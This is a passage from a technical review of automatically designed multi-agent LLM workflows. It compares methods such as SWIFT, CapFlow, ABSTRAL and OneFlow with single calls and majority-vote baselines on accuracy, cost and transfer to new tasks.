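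The savings apply only to design. On MATH, SWIFT's workflow costs 0.36 cents per problem to run, about the same as AFlow's. MaAS costs only a quarter as much per problem, so it becomes cheaper than SWIFT overall after about 1,250 queries, although its accuracy is three points lower. SWIFT also depends on five earlier source searches, and if a developer had to pay for all of them, it would break even with AFlow after about five new tasks.

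#### Benchmarks outside the source pool

Five benchmarks were missing from the source pool entirely. The table pairs each with the source tasks it most resembles.

| New benchmark | Similar source tasks | Single call | SWIFT | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (school arithmetic) | GSM8K | 96.9% | 98.5% | 2 |
| SVAMP (school arithmetic with tricky wording) | GSM8K | 81.0% | 95.8% | 7 |
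| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | GSM8K, MATH | 52.9% | 79.9% | 5 |
| AIME 2024–25 (competition maths) | MATH | 8.3% | 14.6% | 7 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | HumanEval, MBPP | 31.6% | 34.3% | 5–6 |

The gains on SVAMP and AQuA are large, but Du and colleagues compared SWIFT only with a single call on the last four benchmarks. The AQuA workflow solves each problem three times, votes and extracts a letter, which is close to CoT-SC. Without a CoT-SC score on AQuA, the result doesn't show whether transfer added anything to ordinary voting. The AIME gain is three more problems out of 48. On BigCodeBench, 71% of the failures came from Python packages missing from the test environment, so the small gain is weak evidence about transfer.

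One AQuA question shows how transferred instructions can mislead a model. An orange costs 18, a pineapple 27 and a grape 15, and the task is to find the price of a mango. Each price is three times the number of letters in the fruit's name, so the answer is 15. The model followed the workflow's instructions to solve the question as a maths problem and answered 20. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that transfer can do harm when the new task needs a different strategy.

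#### What the workflow examples contribute

Du and colleagues also removed or altered parts of SWIFT's prompt. The first row of this table shows the scores for a single call, which come from their main comparison.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 87.5 | 46.3 | 87.1 | 71.8 | 73.2 |
| Full SWIFT | 94.3 | 55.1 | 95.4 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| No design rules | 88.8 | 49.6 | 93.1 | 81.5 | 78.3 |
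| No output contracts | 89.9 | 50.4 | 90.8 | 80.7 | 77.9 |
| Random operator names | 89.7 | 49.6 | 91.6 | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| Examples from the wrong domain | 89.3 | 47.7 | 87.0 | 70.4 | 73.6 |
| No example workflows | 91.2 | 2.5 | 84.7 | 72.4 | 62.7 |

Operator names seem to matter quite a lot to SWIFT. Replacing them all with random strings removed 5.0 of the 8.9 points that SWIFT gains over a single call with no workflow. Du and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly convey topology, not the meaning of the names, because SWIFT kept over 93% of its average score. But a single call already gets 89% of that score.

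The collapse on MATH without examples is probably due to formatting or faulty code. A single call solves 46% of these problems, so a workflow that scores 2.5% must be losing correct answers somewhere. The MATH scorer expects the answer in a particular LaTeX format, and the examples show the model how to write a final step that extracts it.

Removing the output contracts lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 2.6 to 4.7 points. Du and colleagues say that it also made the workflows larger and more expensive, because the model added votes and retries to compensate for uncertain formats. By their own counts, the workflow grew on only two benchmarks, from two steps to five on GSM8K and from two to six on HumanEval. It stayed at three steps on MBPP and shrank from seven to five on MATH. These counts are also doubtful, because the workflows printed in the paper as SWIFT's output for GSM8K,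 MATH and HumanEval have five, five and six steps, which are the counts given for the versions without contracts.

How well SWIFT's workflows perform also depends on the executor. With Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on MATH fell from 58.2% for a single call to 48.4% with the workflow. Du and colleagues suspect that this model did not follow instructions reliably enough to complete the sequence of sampling, voting and formatting steps.

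If maths needs one structure and code another, an engineer could write both templates by hand and skip the generator. Du and colleagues did not test SWIFT against such templates, which would be the hardest baseline for it to beat.

### One topology generator for many domains

*OFA-MAS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to generate the topology. Earlier generators of this kind needed separate training for each benchmark, but OFA-MAS uses one network for all of them. It still produces a separate graph for each query, so the generator is transferred between tasks rather than a fixed design.

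The network adds one agent at a time. It picks a role from a pool of 19, such as mathematician or inspector, and then decides which of the existing agents should send their output to the new one. The probability of a graph $G$ for query $Q$ is therefore

$$P(G \mid Q) = \prod_{t} \left[ P(v_t \mid G_{<t}, Q) \prod_{j<t} P(e_{j \to t} \mid v_t, G_{<t}, Q) \right],$$

where $v_t$ is the role of agent $t$, $G_{<t}$ is the graph so far, and $e_{j \to t}$ records whether an arrow runs from agent $j$ to agent $t$. Eight sub-networks each make a prediction, and the query determines how much weight each one gets. This lets coding and maths queries rely on different sub-networks.

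Training has three stages. The network first learns what a valid graph looks like from 800 standard graphs, such as chains, stars and trees, without any queries. It then learns from invented queries, each paired with a design that a language model considered suitable. In the last stage, the researchers take 40 real queries from each of six benchmarks, run them under several standard topologies, and train on the topologies that did best.

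With GPT-4o as the executor, the fully trained version averaged 93.0% on the six benchmarks, compared with 91.4% for the best method trained separately for each benchmark. A version that skipped the last stage and trained on no benchmark queries averaged 92.2%. This second result is better evidence of transfer than the first, although the invented queries covered the same kinds of work as the benchmarks (maths, code and multiple-choice questions). That version's lead over the separately trained method came entirely from HumanEval and MultiArith.

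Random graphs with random roles averaged 85.3% in the same comparison, outperforming a fixed chain, tree or fully connected graph. This makes it less likely that these tasks need one particular topology.

On GAIA, which Li and colleagues used as their unseen task, OFA-MAS scored 8.79% and a simple chain scored 7.38%. These scores weight the three difficulty levels equally. OFA-MAS answered 16 of the 165 questions correctly and the chain answered 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agents also had no tools, so they could answer few of the questions under any topology.

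#### Learned starting points

*Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) transfers less of the design. Its method, TopoPrior, proposes an initial graph for each query, which an existing query-level method then refines. Starting from a good graph is meant to reduce the work left for that second method.

TopoPrior trains on queries paired with graphs that another design method produced. An encoder compresses each pair into a short list of numbers $z$, and a generator tries to rebuild the graph $G$ from $z$ and the query $q$. Training maximises

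$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim e(z \mid G, q)}\left[\log p(G \mid z, q)\right] - \text{KL}\left(e(z \mid G, q) \,\|\, r(z \mid q)\right),$$

where $e$ is the encoder, $p$ is the generator and $r$ predicts $z$ from the query alone. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second penalises any gap between the encoder's output and what $r$ can predict, since a new query arrives without a reference graph and the system has only $r$ to rely on. A further term discourages $z$ from revealing which domain the query came from, so that patterns learned in one domain can carry over to another.

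On MMLU, with Llama 3 8B as the executor, TopoPrior raised the accuracy of its best partner method from 65.6% to 68.5% and cut its token use by about 40%. The "domains" in this test are groups of MMLU subjects, such as law or natural sciences, and the training data covered all of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested TopoPrior separately on new domains, where it raised accuracy from 71.4% to 73.5% on astronomy questions and from 61.8% to 64.3% on genomics questions. Adding a specialist role for each subject raised accuracy by less than one further percentage point. However, the role pool already included experts in physics and the life sciences, so neither subject was far from those the existing roles covered.

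Generating the training graphs took about 120 million tokens, and each later query saves about 322. The method therefore saves tokens overall only after roughly 373,000 queries.

### Composing workflows from learned parts

Wang and colleagues' CapFlow transfers whole workflows instead of graphs. The researchers collected over 180 workflows, with records of which problems each one solved, and used them to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The fine-tuned model reads a query and writes a workflow in one pass, and GPT-4o-mini then runs it.

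Ordinary fine-tuning changes the model in the same way for every query. CapFlow instead learns eight small sets of changes, meant to capture reusable skills such as verification or aggregation, and mixes them differently for each query. For a weight matrix $M$ in the model, the adjusted matrix is

$$M(q) = M + \sum_{k} \alpha_k(q)\, \Delta B_k,$$

where $\Delta B_k$ is one learned set of changes and $\alpha_k(q)$ is its weight for query $q$. Only the three sets with the highest weights are active. To learn the weights, CapFlow leaves out one set at a time and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write a given workflow. If the workflow solved the problem, sets whose removal hurts gain weight for similar queries. If it failed, they lose weight.

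The table compares CapFlow's results on datasets it was not trained on with those of an AFlow search run directly on each dataset. SciBench, like GPQA, contains science questions.

| Dataset | CoT-SC | AFlow, searched on this dataset | CapFlow, not trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 82.1 | 85.9 | 86.4 |
| DROP | 83.3 | 85.8 | 86.3 |
| HumanEval | 92.4 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| MBPP | 72.7 | 83.0 | 82.1 |
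| GSM8K | 90.2 | 93.9 | 92.5 |
| MATH | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.3 |
| SciBench | 27.3 | 41.4 | 41.6 |
| GPQA | 36.0 | 42.2 | 42.4 |
| Average | 67.2 | 72.9 | 72.4 |

Without any search on the new dataset, CapFlow comes within half a point of AFlow. It also beats CoT-SC by five points, a comparison missing from SWIFT's tests on its later benchmarks. On MATH, though, AFlow loses most of its advantage over CoT-SC.

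The science result is the strongest evidence here for transfer to a new domain, but it depends on one setting. With eight sets and three active, CapFlow averaged 42.0% on the two science datasets. Five other settings scored between 36.7% and 38.2%, above CoT-SC but below AFlow's 41.8%. If the researchers chose the setting after seeing these scores, the science questions influenced the design somewhat and were not fully unseen.

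### Design knowledge that people can read

SWIFT's design rules are already written in plain language. ABSTRAL, the method of Song, Yue and Pang (2026), in *ABSTRAL*, takes this further and makes a readable document the main product of the search. The document has four sections:

- Domain knowledge contains facts and rules about the task, such as "verify account ownership before balance modification".
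- Topology reasoning explains which structure suits which kind of task.
- Role templates describe specialists that proved useful, with their prompts and tools.
- The construction protocol gives the steps for building a working system from the other sections.

A meta-agent builds a system from the document, runs it, compares failed runs with successful ones, and edits the section responsible for each failure. For example, it adds a domain rule when an agent draws a wrong conclusion from correct information, and a specialist when an agent struggles with incompatible jobs. On a benchmark of banking tasks, the meta-agent created a credit application specialist that checks income, credit score and credit limit, in that order, before approving anything.

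A readable document lets a developer check the reasoning behind a design, correct it, and carry over only the sections that apply to the next task.

Song and colleagues also claim that the knowledge transfers to new domains, but their experiment does not test this because its three consecutive searches all used the same set of banking tasks. The second search kept the domain knowledge from the first and started at 50% accuracy, whereas the first had started at 35% and took three rounds to reach 50%. Each round used only 20 tasks, so the difference in starting accuracy amounts to three tasks. The second search also began with a different topology, which may explain some of the difference. Facts about banking are the part of the document least likely to help in another domain. Song and colleagues list a test across the benchmark's seven domains as future work.

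*Strategist* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stores designs as code in a shared library, along with measurements and notes on when each one works. GPT-6 writes the designs, and small Qwen3 models run them. Each search adds its designs to the library, and later searches can reuse them as components.

After searching on 30 benchmarks, Lu and colleagues tested the library on ten others without searching again. For each new benchmark, GPT-6 retrieved five designs, wrote prompts for them and kept one based on their results on up to 300 labelled questions. The chosen designs averaged 81.4%, compared with 77.8% for whichever of 108 baseline configurations did best on a smaller training sample. About two thirds of the gain came from two reading benchmarks, BoolQ and DROP, and on BoolQ the retrieved design cost 32 times as much as the baseline.

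This is the broadest test of transfer, since the benchmarks include commonsense, logic and general knowledge as well as maths. But Lu and colleagues chose the ten at random from a pool of 40, so most are closely related to some of the other 30 (MATH500 to GSM8K and AIME, for example). The comparison also cannot separate the library's value from GPT-6's skill at writing prompts.

### How different the new tasks were

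Withholding one benchmark can still leave similar benchmarks from the same domain available. When Du and colleagues tested SWIFT on HumanEval, the prompt could still include a workflow for MBPP, a very similar benchmark. Wang and colleagues also describe their main transfer test as leaving out one dataset at a time, although the labels in their results suggest they left out a whole domain.

Giving SWIFT examples from the wrong domain comes closer to testing transfer to distant tasks. Its average then fell to 73.6%, almost the same as the 73.2% for a single call. On HumanEval and MBPP it did no better than a single call, even though the prompt still contained the operators for running and testing code. SWIFT's advantage therefore depends on having a workflow from the right domain. Du and colleagues similarly conclude that good topologies are specific to a domain but carry over between tasks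 within it.

Borrowing a workflow from an earlier search is useful for a developer with another maths or coding task, because published searches already cover those domains well. It helps much less with contract review or medical triage, where there may be no earlier search to borrow from. Du and colleagues suggest using the similarity between the new task and the old ones to predict whether transfer will work, but they leave this as an open problem. For now, a developer has to check a borrowed workflow on labelled examples from the new task, a step that transfer was supposed to make unnecessary.

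## The case for a single agent sampled several times

A developer with no labelled examples can also skip the design step, ask one agent the same question several times and take the majority answer. Supporters of this approach argue that most of the gains credited to automated designs come from making more model calls, and that a vote among independent samples uses those calls equally well and costs less.

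A debate experiment by Choi, Zhu and Li shows how a gain from extra calls can be mistaken for a benefit of collaboration. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed its results, which cover 14 pairs of models and benchmarks. One agent answering once averaged 67.0%. A majority vote among five agents' first answers, before any of them had read the others' work, averaged 74.7%, almost 8 points higher. After the same five agents debated, the average fell about 3 points to 71.5%, which would look like a 4.5-point gain from debate if compared only with the single answer.

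Sajjadi Mohammadabadi splits the apparent gain into two parts:

$$p_A - p_G = \left[p_A - f(B)\right] + \left[f(B) - p_G\right].$$

Here $p_A$ is the accuracy of the multi-agent system, $p_G$ is the accuracy of a single call, and $f(B)$ is the best accuracy that agents can reach without communicating on the multi-agent system's budget $B$. The first bracket is the effect of coordination, and the second is the effect of extra computation. Nobody knows $f(B)$ exactly, so the measured accuracy of a vote has to stand in for it. We can conclude that coordination helped only if the system beat a vote that used at least as many resources, and we can rule out a gain if a vote that used no more resources did as well.

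Matching the budget can take more samples than there are agents. If $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds and read one another's previous answers, the same number of tokens would pay for

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent samples, where $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. With three agents, two rounds and $r = 0.2$, this gives $6 + 1.2 = 7.2$, so a fair test of the debate needs a vote among eight samples.

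Five of the nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined report results for both a single call and a vote over several calls. In those five, 123 multi-agent configurations beat the single call, but 53 of the 123 failed to beat the vote. The nine studies are not a representative sample, since six of them were designed as sceptical tests of claims about multi-agent systems.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that discussion helps. If every agent receives the same prompt, their messages cannot add any information about the answer beyond what the prompt contains. Discussion can still help by giving the model more computation, so experiments are needed to determine whether it beats voting. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Debate scored 56.7%, and a vote among 16 samples scored 58.1% with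 29% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. However, the five debating agents all agreed on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Agents tend to copy the answers they read, which makes voting less effective because it works best when errors are independent.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both kinds of system the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that combine several facts, and found that the single agent consistently did as well or better. The results are closer to a tie than the title suggests, though. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's count, the multi-agent system came out ahead in 32 of the paper's 96 comparisons and trailed by 0.7 points on average.

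### Six automatic methods against a five-sample vote

Most of this evidence concerns hand-made debates, but Jwalapuram and colleagues tested automatically designed systems, including ADAS, AFlow, MaAS and MAS-ZERO. They also tested DyLAN, which runs a team of four agents for up to three rounds and has a model rank them to select the most useful, and MAS-Orchestra, which uses a trained model to hand each query to a standard design such as debate or self-refinement. Several of the researchers had helped to build MAS-ZERO or MAS-Orchestra, so they had little reason to make those two look bad.

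The baseline was CoT-SC with five samples. The executors were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA), HLE-Maths (the maths questions from Humanity's Last Exam), SWE-Bench Lite and BrowseComp-Plus (research questions about a fixed collection of documents). Each test set had 166 to 268 problems.

The table gives the GPT-5 results in percent. The last column gives the total cost for the four benchmarks, including search and validation. The total for MAS-Orchestra excludes the cost of training its model, which its developers had already trained.

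| Method | GPQA-Diamond | HLE-Maths | SWE-Bench Lite | BrowseComp-Plus | Average | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain-of-thought call | 87.1 | 29.9 | 43.9 | 83.3 | 61.1 | $68 |
| CoT-SC, five samples | 87.3 | 33.9 | 57.1 | 83.9 | 65.6 | $516 |
| DyLAN | 82.3 | 35.5 | 56.0 | 76.2 | 62.5 | $426 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5 | 37.6 | 41.8 | 77.9 | 60.7 | $360 |
| MAS-ZERO | 86.7 | 38.2 | 45.5 | 71.6 | 60.5 | $4,294 |
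| MaAS | 86.9 | 35.3 | 32.7 | 81.5 | 59.1 | $481 |
| AFlow | 84.1 | 32.7 | 39.1 | 75.8 | 57.9 | $2,247 |
| ADAS | 85.2 | 34.6 | 27.2 | 67.6 | 53.7 | $2,454 |

Five of the six methods had a lower average score than a single call. This is worse than the argument about extra samples predicts, because there is hardly any gain to explain. The results with GPT-4o were similar, and CoT-SC beat all six methods on HLE-Maths, SWE-Bench Lite and BrowseComp-Plus.

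The baseline, CoT-SC, had some advantages. Jwalapuram and colleagues report its best score from their tests of the different systems, rather than an average. On SWE-Bench Lite, CoT-SC with GPT-5 also cost 19 times as much as a single call, although five samples should cost about five times as much, so something besides voting may have contributed to its 13-point lead over the single call. Without SWE-Bench Lite, CoT-SC still has the highest average in the table, but MAS-ZERO, MaAS and MAS-Orchestra come within four points of it.

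#### Where the money went

Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that automatic designs cost up to ten times as much as CoT-SC. Some individual results are higher, such as MAS-ZERO on BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5, which cost about 20 times as much. But DyLAN, MaAS and MAS-Orchestra cost less than CoT-SC in total.

The small test sets inflate the ratio for AFlow and ADAS. AFlow's default search makes up to 3,200 attempts at validation problems (20 rounds, each with five passes over 32 problems), while the GPQA test set has only 166 questions. Spread over a million queries, the search would add little to each one. MAS-ZERO designs a new system for every query, so its design work can't be spread out this way. Running more queries also wouldn't make any of the designed systems more accurate.

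#### The exception on hard maths

On HLE-Maths, five of the six methods beat CoT-SC with GPT-5. MAS-ZERO gained 4.3 points but cost 11 times as much, while MAS-Orchestra gained 3.7 points and cost 27% more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MaAS scored 34.5% and DyLAN 32.1%, compared with 26.2% for CoT-SC, although each of these figures comes from a single run.

Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that complex designs need a strong model to work. GPT-4o solved under 5% of these problems under any arrangement, which fits their explanation. Two simpler causes could also explain the gains. Unlike CoT-SC, MaAS could write and run programs on this benchmark. And nobody ran CoT-SC with MAS-ZERO's budget, which would have allowed more than 50 samples per problem. The HLE-Maths gains are real, but the experiment doesn't show that coordination produced them.

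The paper also says that significant gains occurred only on HLE-Maths, but this overlooks DyLAN's results on GPQA-Diamond. DyLAN beat CoT-SC there by about four points with both GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 47% and 66% of CoT-SC's cost. These gains may be due to chance, since four points is only seven questions and DyLAN lost by five points with GPT-5.

### What the automatic designs contained

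Jwalapuram and colleagues also examined 14 final AFlow workflows and found that seven ran one prompt three times and had a model select an answer. Four of those seven did worse than CoT-SC, which they closely resemble. The researchers conclude that AFlow's search mostly rediscovers repeated sampling.

Their set-up made this outcome likely. They gave AFlow only three operators: a plain call, a chain-of-thought call and an ensemble step. The most obvious workflow to build from these is to sample several answers and choose one. AFlow's largest gains in its original paper came from workflows that run code, and this version had no ready-made operator for that. The finding is therefore weak evidence about what AFlow does with its full set of operators.

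ADAS can write any program, so its designs are more informative. On GPQA-Diamond, designs that included some form of voting averaged 82.2%, 1.3 points above the average for all ADAS designs. Other ways of coordinating agents added almost nothing. Validation accuracy often peaked early in the search and then fell, which fits the earlier finding by El and colleagues that showing the meta-agent its past designs did more harm than good.

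El and colleagues also found that the designs from such searches behave alike. For each pair of designs, they measured how far the correct answers overlap. For questions that are simply right or wrong, the measure is

$$\text{similarity}(A, B) = \frac{n_{AB}}{\sqrt{n_A n_B}},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of questions that each design answers correctly, and $n_{AB}$ is the number that both do. Suppose two designs each get 60 out of 100 right. If they solve the same 60, the similarity is 1. If their successes are independent, they share about 36 and the similarity is 0.6.

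Low diversity weakens the case for keeping several designs and choosing among them. But the similarity measure makes accurate designs look alike. Two designs that each get 90 out of 100 right must have at least 80 correct answers in common, so their similarity is at least 0.89. El and colleagues acknowledge this bias and report similar trends with a second measure.

El and colleagues' results also contain some evidence of variety among the designs. On MGSM, a set of school maths questions, between 89% and 95% of the questions were solved by at least one of 90 designs, though the best design in each search averaged only 41% to 57%. A system that could recognise the right answer would gain a lot from having all 90. But 90 samples from one design might cover just as many questions, and they did not run that comparison.

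#### How the query-level methods made their choices

With GPT-4o, the model that picks MAS-ZERO's final answer chose the first of the nine candidates more than 45% of the time. It chose one of the five candidates from custom workflows, which account for most of the cost, less than 15% of the time. Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards early positions. But the first candidate is always a plain chain-of-thought answer, so the model may be choosing it for its content instead. When several candidates agree, it also makes no difference which of them the model picks. Shuffling the candidates would show whether position or content explains the preference.

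With GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus, MaAS drifted towards single calls. Direct answers made up 74% of the operators it activated, and the average query used only 1.4 calls. When a strong model answers a training question correctly with all four sampled workflows, only the small cost penalty distinguishes them, so the controller learns to favour cheaper ones. On GPQA-Diamond, where the costs differed less, MaAS chose fairly evenly among the operators and used six calls per query.

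Jwalapuram and colleagues count both patterns as failures, but on BrowseComp-Plus the drift toward single calls was reasonable. A single call scored 83.3% and CoT-SC 83.9%, so even a controller that had learned the task perfectly would have chosen single calls for most queries.

MAS-Orchestra showed little sign of matching its designs to the difficulty of the question. It used debate for 79% of HLE-Maths questions and 85% of the much easier GPQA-Diamond questions. It never used CoT-SC on any benchmark.

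### Do roles make a difference?

DyLAN's usual team for GPQA consists of a general assistant, a theoretical physicist, a molecular chemist and a cellular biologist. When Jwalapuram and colleagues replaced the specialists with more general assistants, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 54.4%. The difference is fewer than two questions, so the specialists were about as good as the assistants. The agents rarely had much to discuss, since they agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and in over 90% with GPT-5.

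*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and better controlled test. A team of a planner, an executor and a reviewer works on competition maths and college science problems. In one version, each agent gets a prompt for its role. In the other, all three get the same prompt, which states only that they are solving the problem together and should continue the work. Both versions use the same model, agent order and number of calls.

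The role prompts produced a division of labour. On the maths problems, all three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds with roles, compared with at least 85% without them. But this did not make the team's first answer more accurate. On the same problems, removing the roles left accuracy unchanged with gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B, and raised it by five points with gpt-oss-120b.

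Roles did matter after a wrong first answer. Once the third agent approved an answer, an evaluator that knew the solution marked it and gave a hint if it was wrong. With gemma-4 on the maths problems, the team without roles eventually corrected 61% of its wrong first answers, compared with 22% for the team with roles. The main obstacle was the reviewer, which often withheld approval. As a result, the team with roles submitted only 1.3 answers per failed problem, compared with 3.2 for the team without roles, and received fewer hints.

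Yang and colleagues then kept the role prompts but submitted an answer in every round, whatever the reviewer decided. On 400 problems, the share of wrong answers corrected rose from 20% to 61%. So the harm came largely from the reviewer's power to block a submission. But few deployed systems have an evaluator that knows the answer, and a strict reviewer may be worth having when each submission is expensive or can't be undone.

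The wording of a role can still matter. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports that role prompts for single models worked best when they included the word "expert". Removing it, or replacing it with "top" or "amateur", lowered scores with a few exceptions. *One Model, Many Minds* (2026) describes experiments that steer a model towards different roles. The mathematician role did well on maths and the doctor role on medical questions, but general roles such as teacher, skeptic and logician beat the matching specialist on several tasks. The best role also often changed with the model. Developers therefore have to test roles instead of choosing the ones that sound right. A single agent can use a good role prompt as easily as a team can.

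### A task where organisation helps

Problems in common benchmarks may not divide usefully among several agents. Jwalapuram and colleagues therefore built a task with obvious parts, called Synthetic Multi-Hop Financial Reasoning (SMFR). Each of its 588 test problems contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors. Every investor has sold shares in the same stock, but the purchase dates are missing. The question is which investor could have bought first (or last) and still made a given profit.

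In the paper's example, George has already made $957 on other trades that cost about $52,627, and then sells 64 Nvidia shares at $184.84. To make 1% overall, he can have paid at most $x$ per share, where

$$957 + 64(184.84 - x) = 0.01\,(52{,}627 + 64x).$$

This gives $x = \$189.67$, and Nvidia first closed at or below that price on December 29. Michael's limit is $181.82, and his first suitable date is January 20. Kevin has no suitable date, so the answer is George. Each investor's calculation is independent of the others, so separate agents can work on them at the same time.

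The researchers also wrote a system for this task by hand. One agent reads the question and lists the investors, the profit target and the rule for choosing the winner. For each investor, an extractor finds the relevant trades and prices, and a calculator works out the profit and the price limit from those alone. Ordinary Python code passes each step's output to the next and compares the final dates. The table shows the results with GPT-5.

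| System | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-designed system | 96.5% | $555 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 63.0% | $910 |
| DyLAN | 61.3% | $1,190 |
| CoT-SC, five samples | 57.0% | $478 |
| AFlow | 56.9% | $901 |
| MaAS | 54.5% | $795 |
| Single chain-of-thought call | 48.5% | $147 |
| MAS-ZERO | 33.8% | $9,239 |
| ADAS | 20.2% | $427 |

The expert system beat CoT-SC by almost 40 points for 16% more money, so a vote among identical samples is sometimes a poor use of the budget. The best automatic design gained only six points. ADAS and AFlow both write Python and could in principle have produced something like the expert system, but neither came close. The searches were limited to 16 validation problems, and ADAS ran for 10 rounds instead of the usual 30, but the task was designed to make the right structure obvious.

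It is less clear whether using several agents caused the gain. The people who wrote the task also wrote the expert system and built the steps of the solution into it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes the gain as a case of unequal tools, because the expert system used code that CoT-SC did not have. A fairer comparison would be with one agent given the same steps and a Python interpreter, which Jwalapuram and colleagues did not test.

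The gain also depended on the model. With GPT-OSS-120B, the expert system scored 36.1% at about a third of the cost of CoT-SC, which scored 26.1%. With GPT-4o, both scored about 22%, because the model kept making mistakes when finding prices and calculating, and no way of organising the work could correct them.

### One model in every role

A developer can also keep the workflow and drop the separate agents. In most multi-agent systems, every agent is the same model with a different prompt. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* describes how one model can play all the roles in a single conversation. At each step, a program adds the next role's prompt to the end of the conversation, and the model responds with the whole conversation so far in its context.

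Using a single conversation can save money because the model stores its intermediate calculations for text it has already processed in a KV cache. Suppose three agents work in turn on a 1,000-token problem and each writes 200 tokens. Separate agents process 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 tokens of input, a total of 3,600. In a single conversation, the model processes the 1,000 tokens once and then only the 200 new tokens at each of the two later steps, a total of 1,400.

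The researchers tested this with workflows from AFlow and from their own search method, OneFlow. OneFlow follows AFlow's procedure but adds a second meta-agent that reviews each proposal and tries to make it cheaper. The table gives average scores over six maths, coding and reading benchmarks with GPT-4o mini, and the total cost of running all six.

| Method | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
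| CoT-SC, five samples | 73.1 | $4.92 |
| AFlow, separate agents | 78.9 | $6.28 |
| AFlow, one conversation | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow, separate agents | 79.0 | $2.14 |
| OneFlow, one conversation | 79.4 | $1.71 |

Putting AFlow's workflows into one conversation cut their cost by 35% and lowered the average score by 1.2 points. Most of that loss came from HotpotQA, where the score fell from 72.1 to 68.4. One possible reason is that these workflows often sample several answers and then choose among them. In a shared conversation, the model sees its first answer before writing its second, so the samples are no longer independent. The same change did not lower the average score of OneFlow's shorter workflows.

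The savings from the shared conversation are also partly theoretical. GPT-4o mini is available only through its maker's service, so the researchers estimated the cost by counting each token of the final conversation once. They measured real speed only on HumanEval with a small open model, Qwen-3 8B. Sharing the conversation cut the time for AFlow's workflow from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds per problem and made OneFlow's slightly slower. The larger saving in the table comes from OneFlow's simpler designs, which cost about a third as much as AFlow's even with separate agents.

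These results support searching for a workflow, even if one model then runs all of it. AFlow beat CoT-SC by 5.8 points on average, but the CoT-SC baseline looks faulty because it scored 37.7% on MATH, while a single chain-of-thought call scored 50.9%. The researchers set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes repeated answers nearly identical, so voting changes little, but that alone would not make voting so much worse than a single call. Without MATH, AFlow's lead shrinks to 3.3 points.

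A single model cannot imitate a team of different models, because different models make different mistakes and can't share a cache. In a pilot test, AFlow built workflows that combined GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These averaged 79.5, almost the same as OneFlow with GPT-4o mini alone. The test covered only one search method and one pair of models, and the researchers who ran it expect well-designed mixtures to be useful, for example by sending simple jobs to a small model and hard ones to a strong model.

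### When a search is cheaper than a vote

If a searched design and a vote are equally accurate, the design breaks even when its savings per query add up to the cost of the search, as in the comparison with HierFlow. AFlow's search on MATH cost $22.50. If a five-sample vote costs 0.5 cents per query, a design that costs 0.3 cents per query breaks even after 11,250 queries. A design that costs 0.6 cents per query never breaks even, because it is more expensive to run than the vote.

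In the previous table, AFlow's workflows cost more to run than CoT-SC when they use separate agents, so only their higher accuracy can justify the search. When run in a single conversation, they cost 17% less than CoT-SC. OneFlow's workflows with separate agents saved $2.78 each time they ran through the six test sets. If each of the six searches cost $22.50, 49 such runs would recover the $135 total.

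El and colleagues' break-even test compared the search with hand-made systems, including a majority vote. The search passed on only two of the four benchmarks.

Five samples may also be more than the task needs. On GPQA-Diamond with GPT-5, CoT-SC cost $46 and scored 87.3%, while a single call cost $7 and scored 87.1%. A searched design would save money only if it cost less than that single call, and very few workflows do.

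## How much accuracy is lost on unseen tasks and unseen models

A design found by search is more useful if it also works on tasks and models that the search never used. Hu and colleagues reported that theirs did, and several later teams have run similar tests with other methods. In the simplest tests, researchers apply the design unchanged to a new task or model. In SWIFT, Du and colleagues instead have a model write a new workflow for each new task.

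The simplest measure of the loss is the drop in points compared with a design searched on the new task itself. But a drop of 3 points is minor if a search there gains 15 points over hand-made designs, and it wipes out the whole benefit if the search gains only 3. It is therefore more useful to know what share of the gain survives:

$$R = \frac{a_{\text{moved}} - a_{\text{hand}}}{a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{hand}}}$$

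Here $a_{\text{moved}}$ is the score of the design brought from elsewhere, $a_{\text{hand}}$ is the score of the best hand-made design on the new task, and $a_{\text{new}}$ is the score of a design searched on the new task. $R$ is 1 if nothing is lost, 0 if the moved design only matches the best hand-made one, and negative if it does worse. Calculating $R$ requires a search on the new task, which many experiments lack. $R$ also means little when the available gain is about the size of the margin of error.

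### From school maths to other benchmarks

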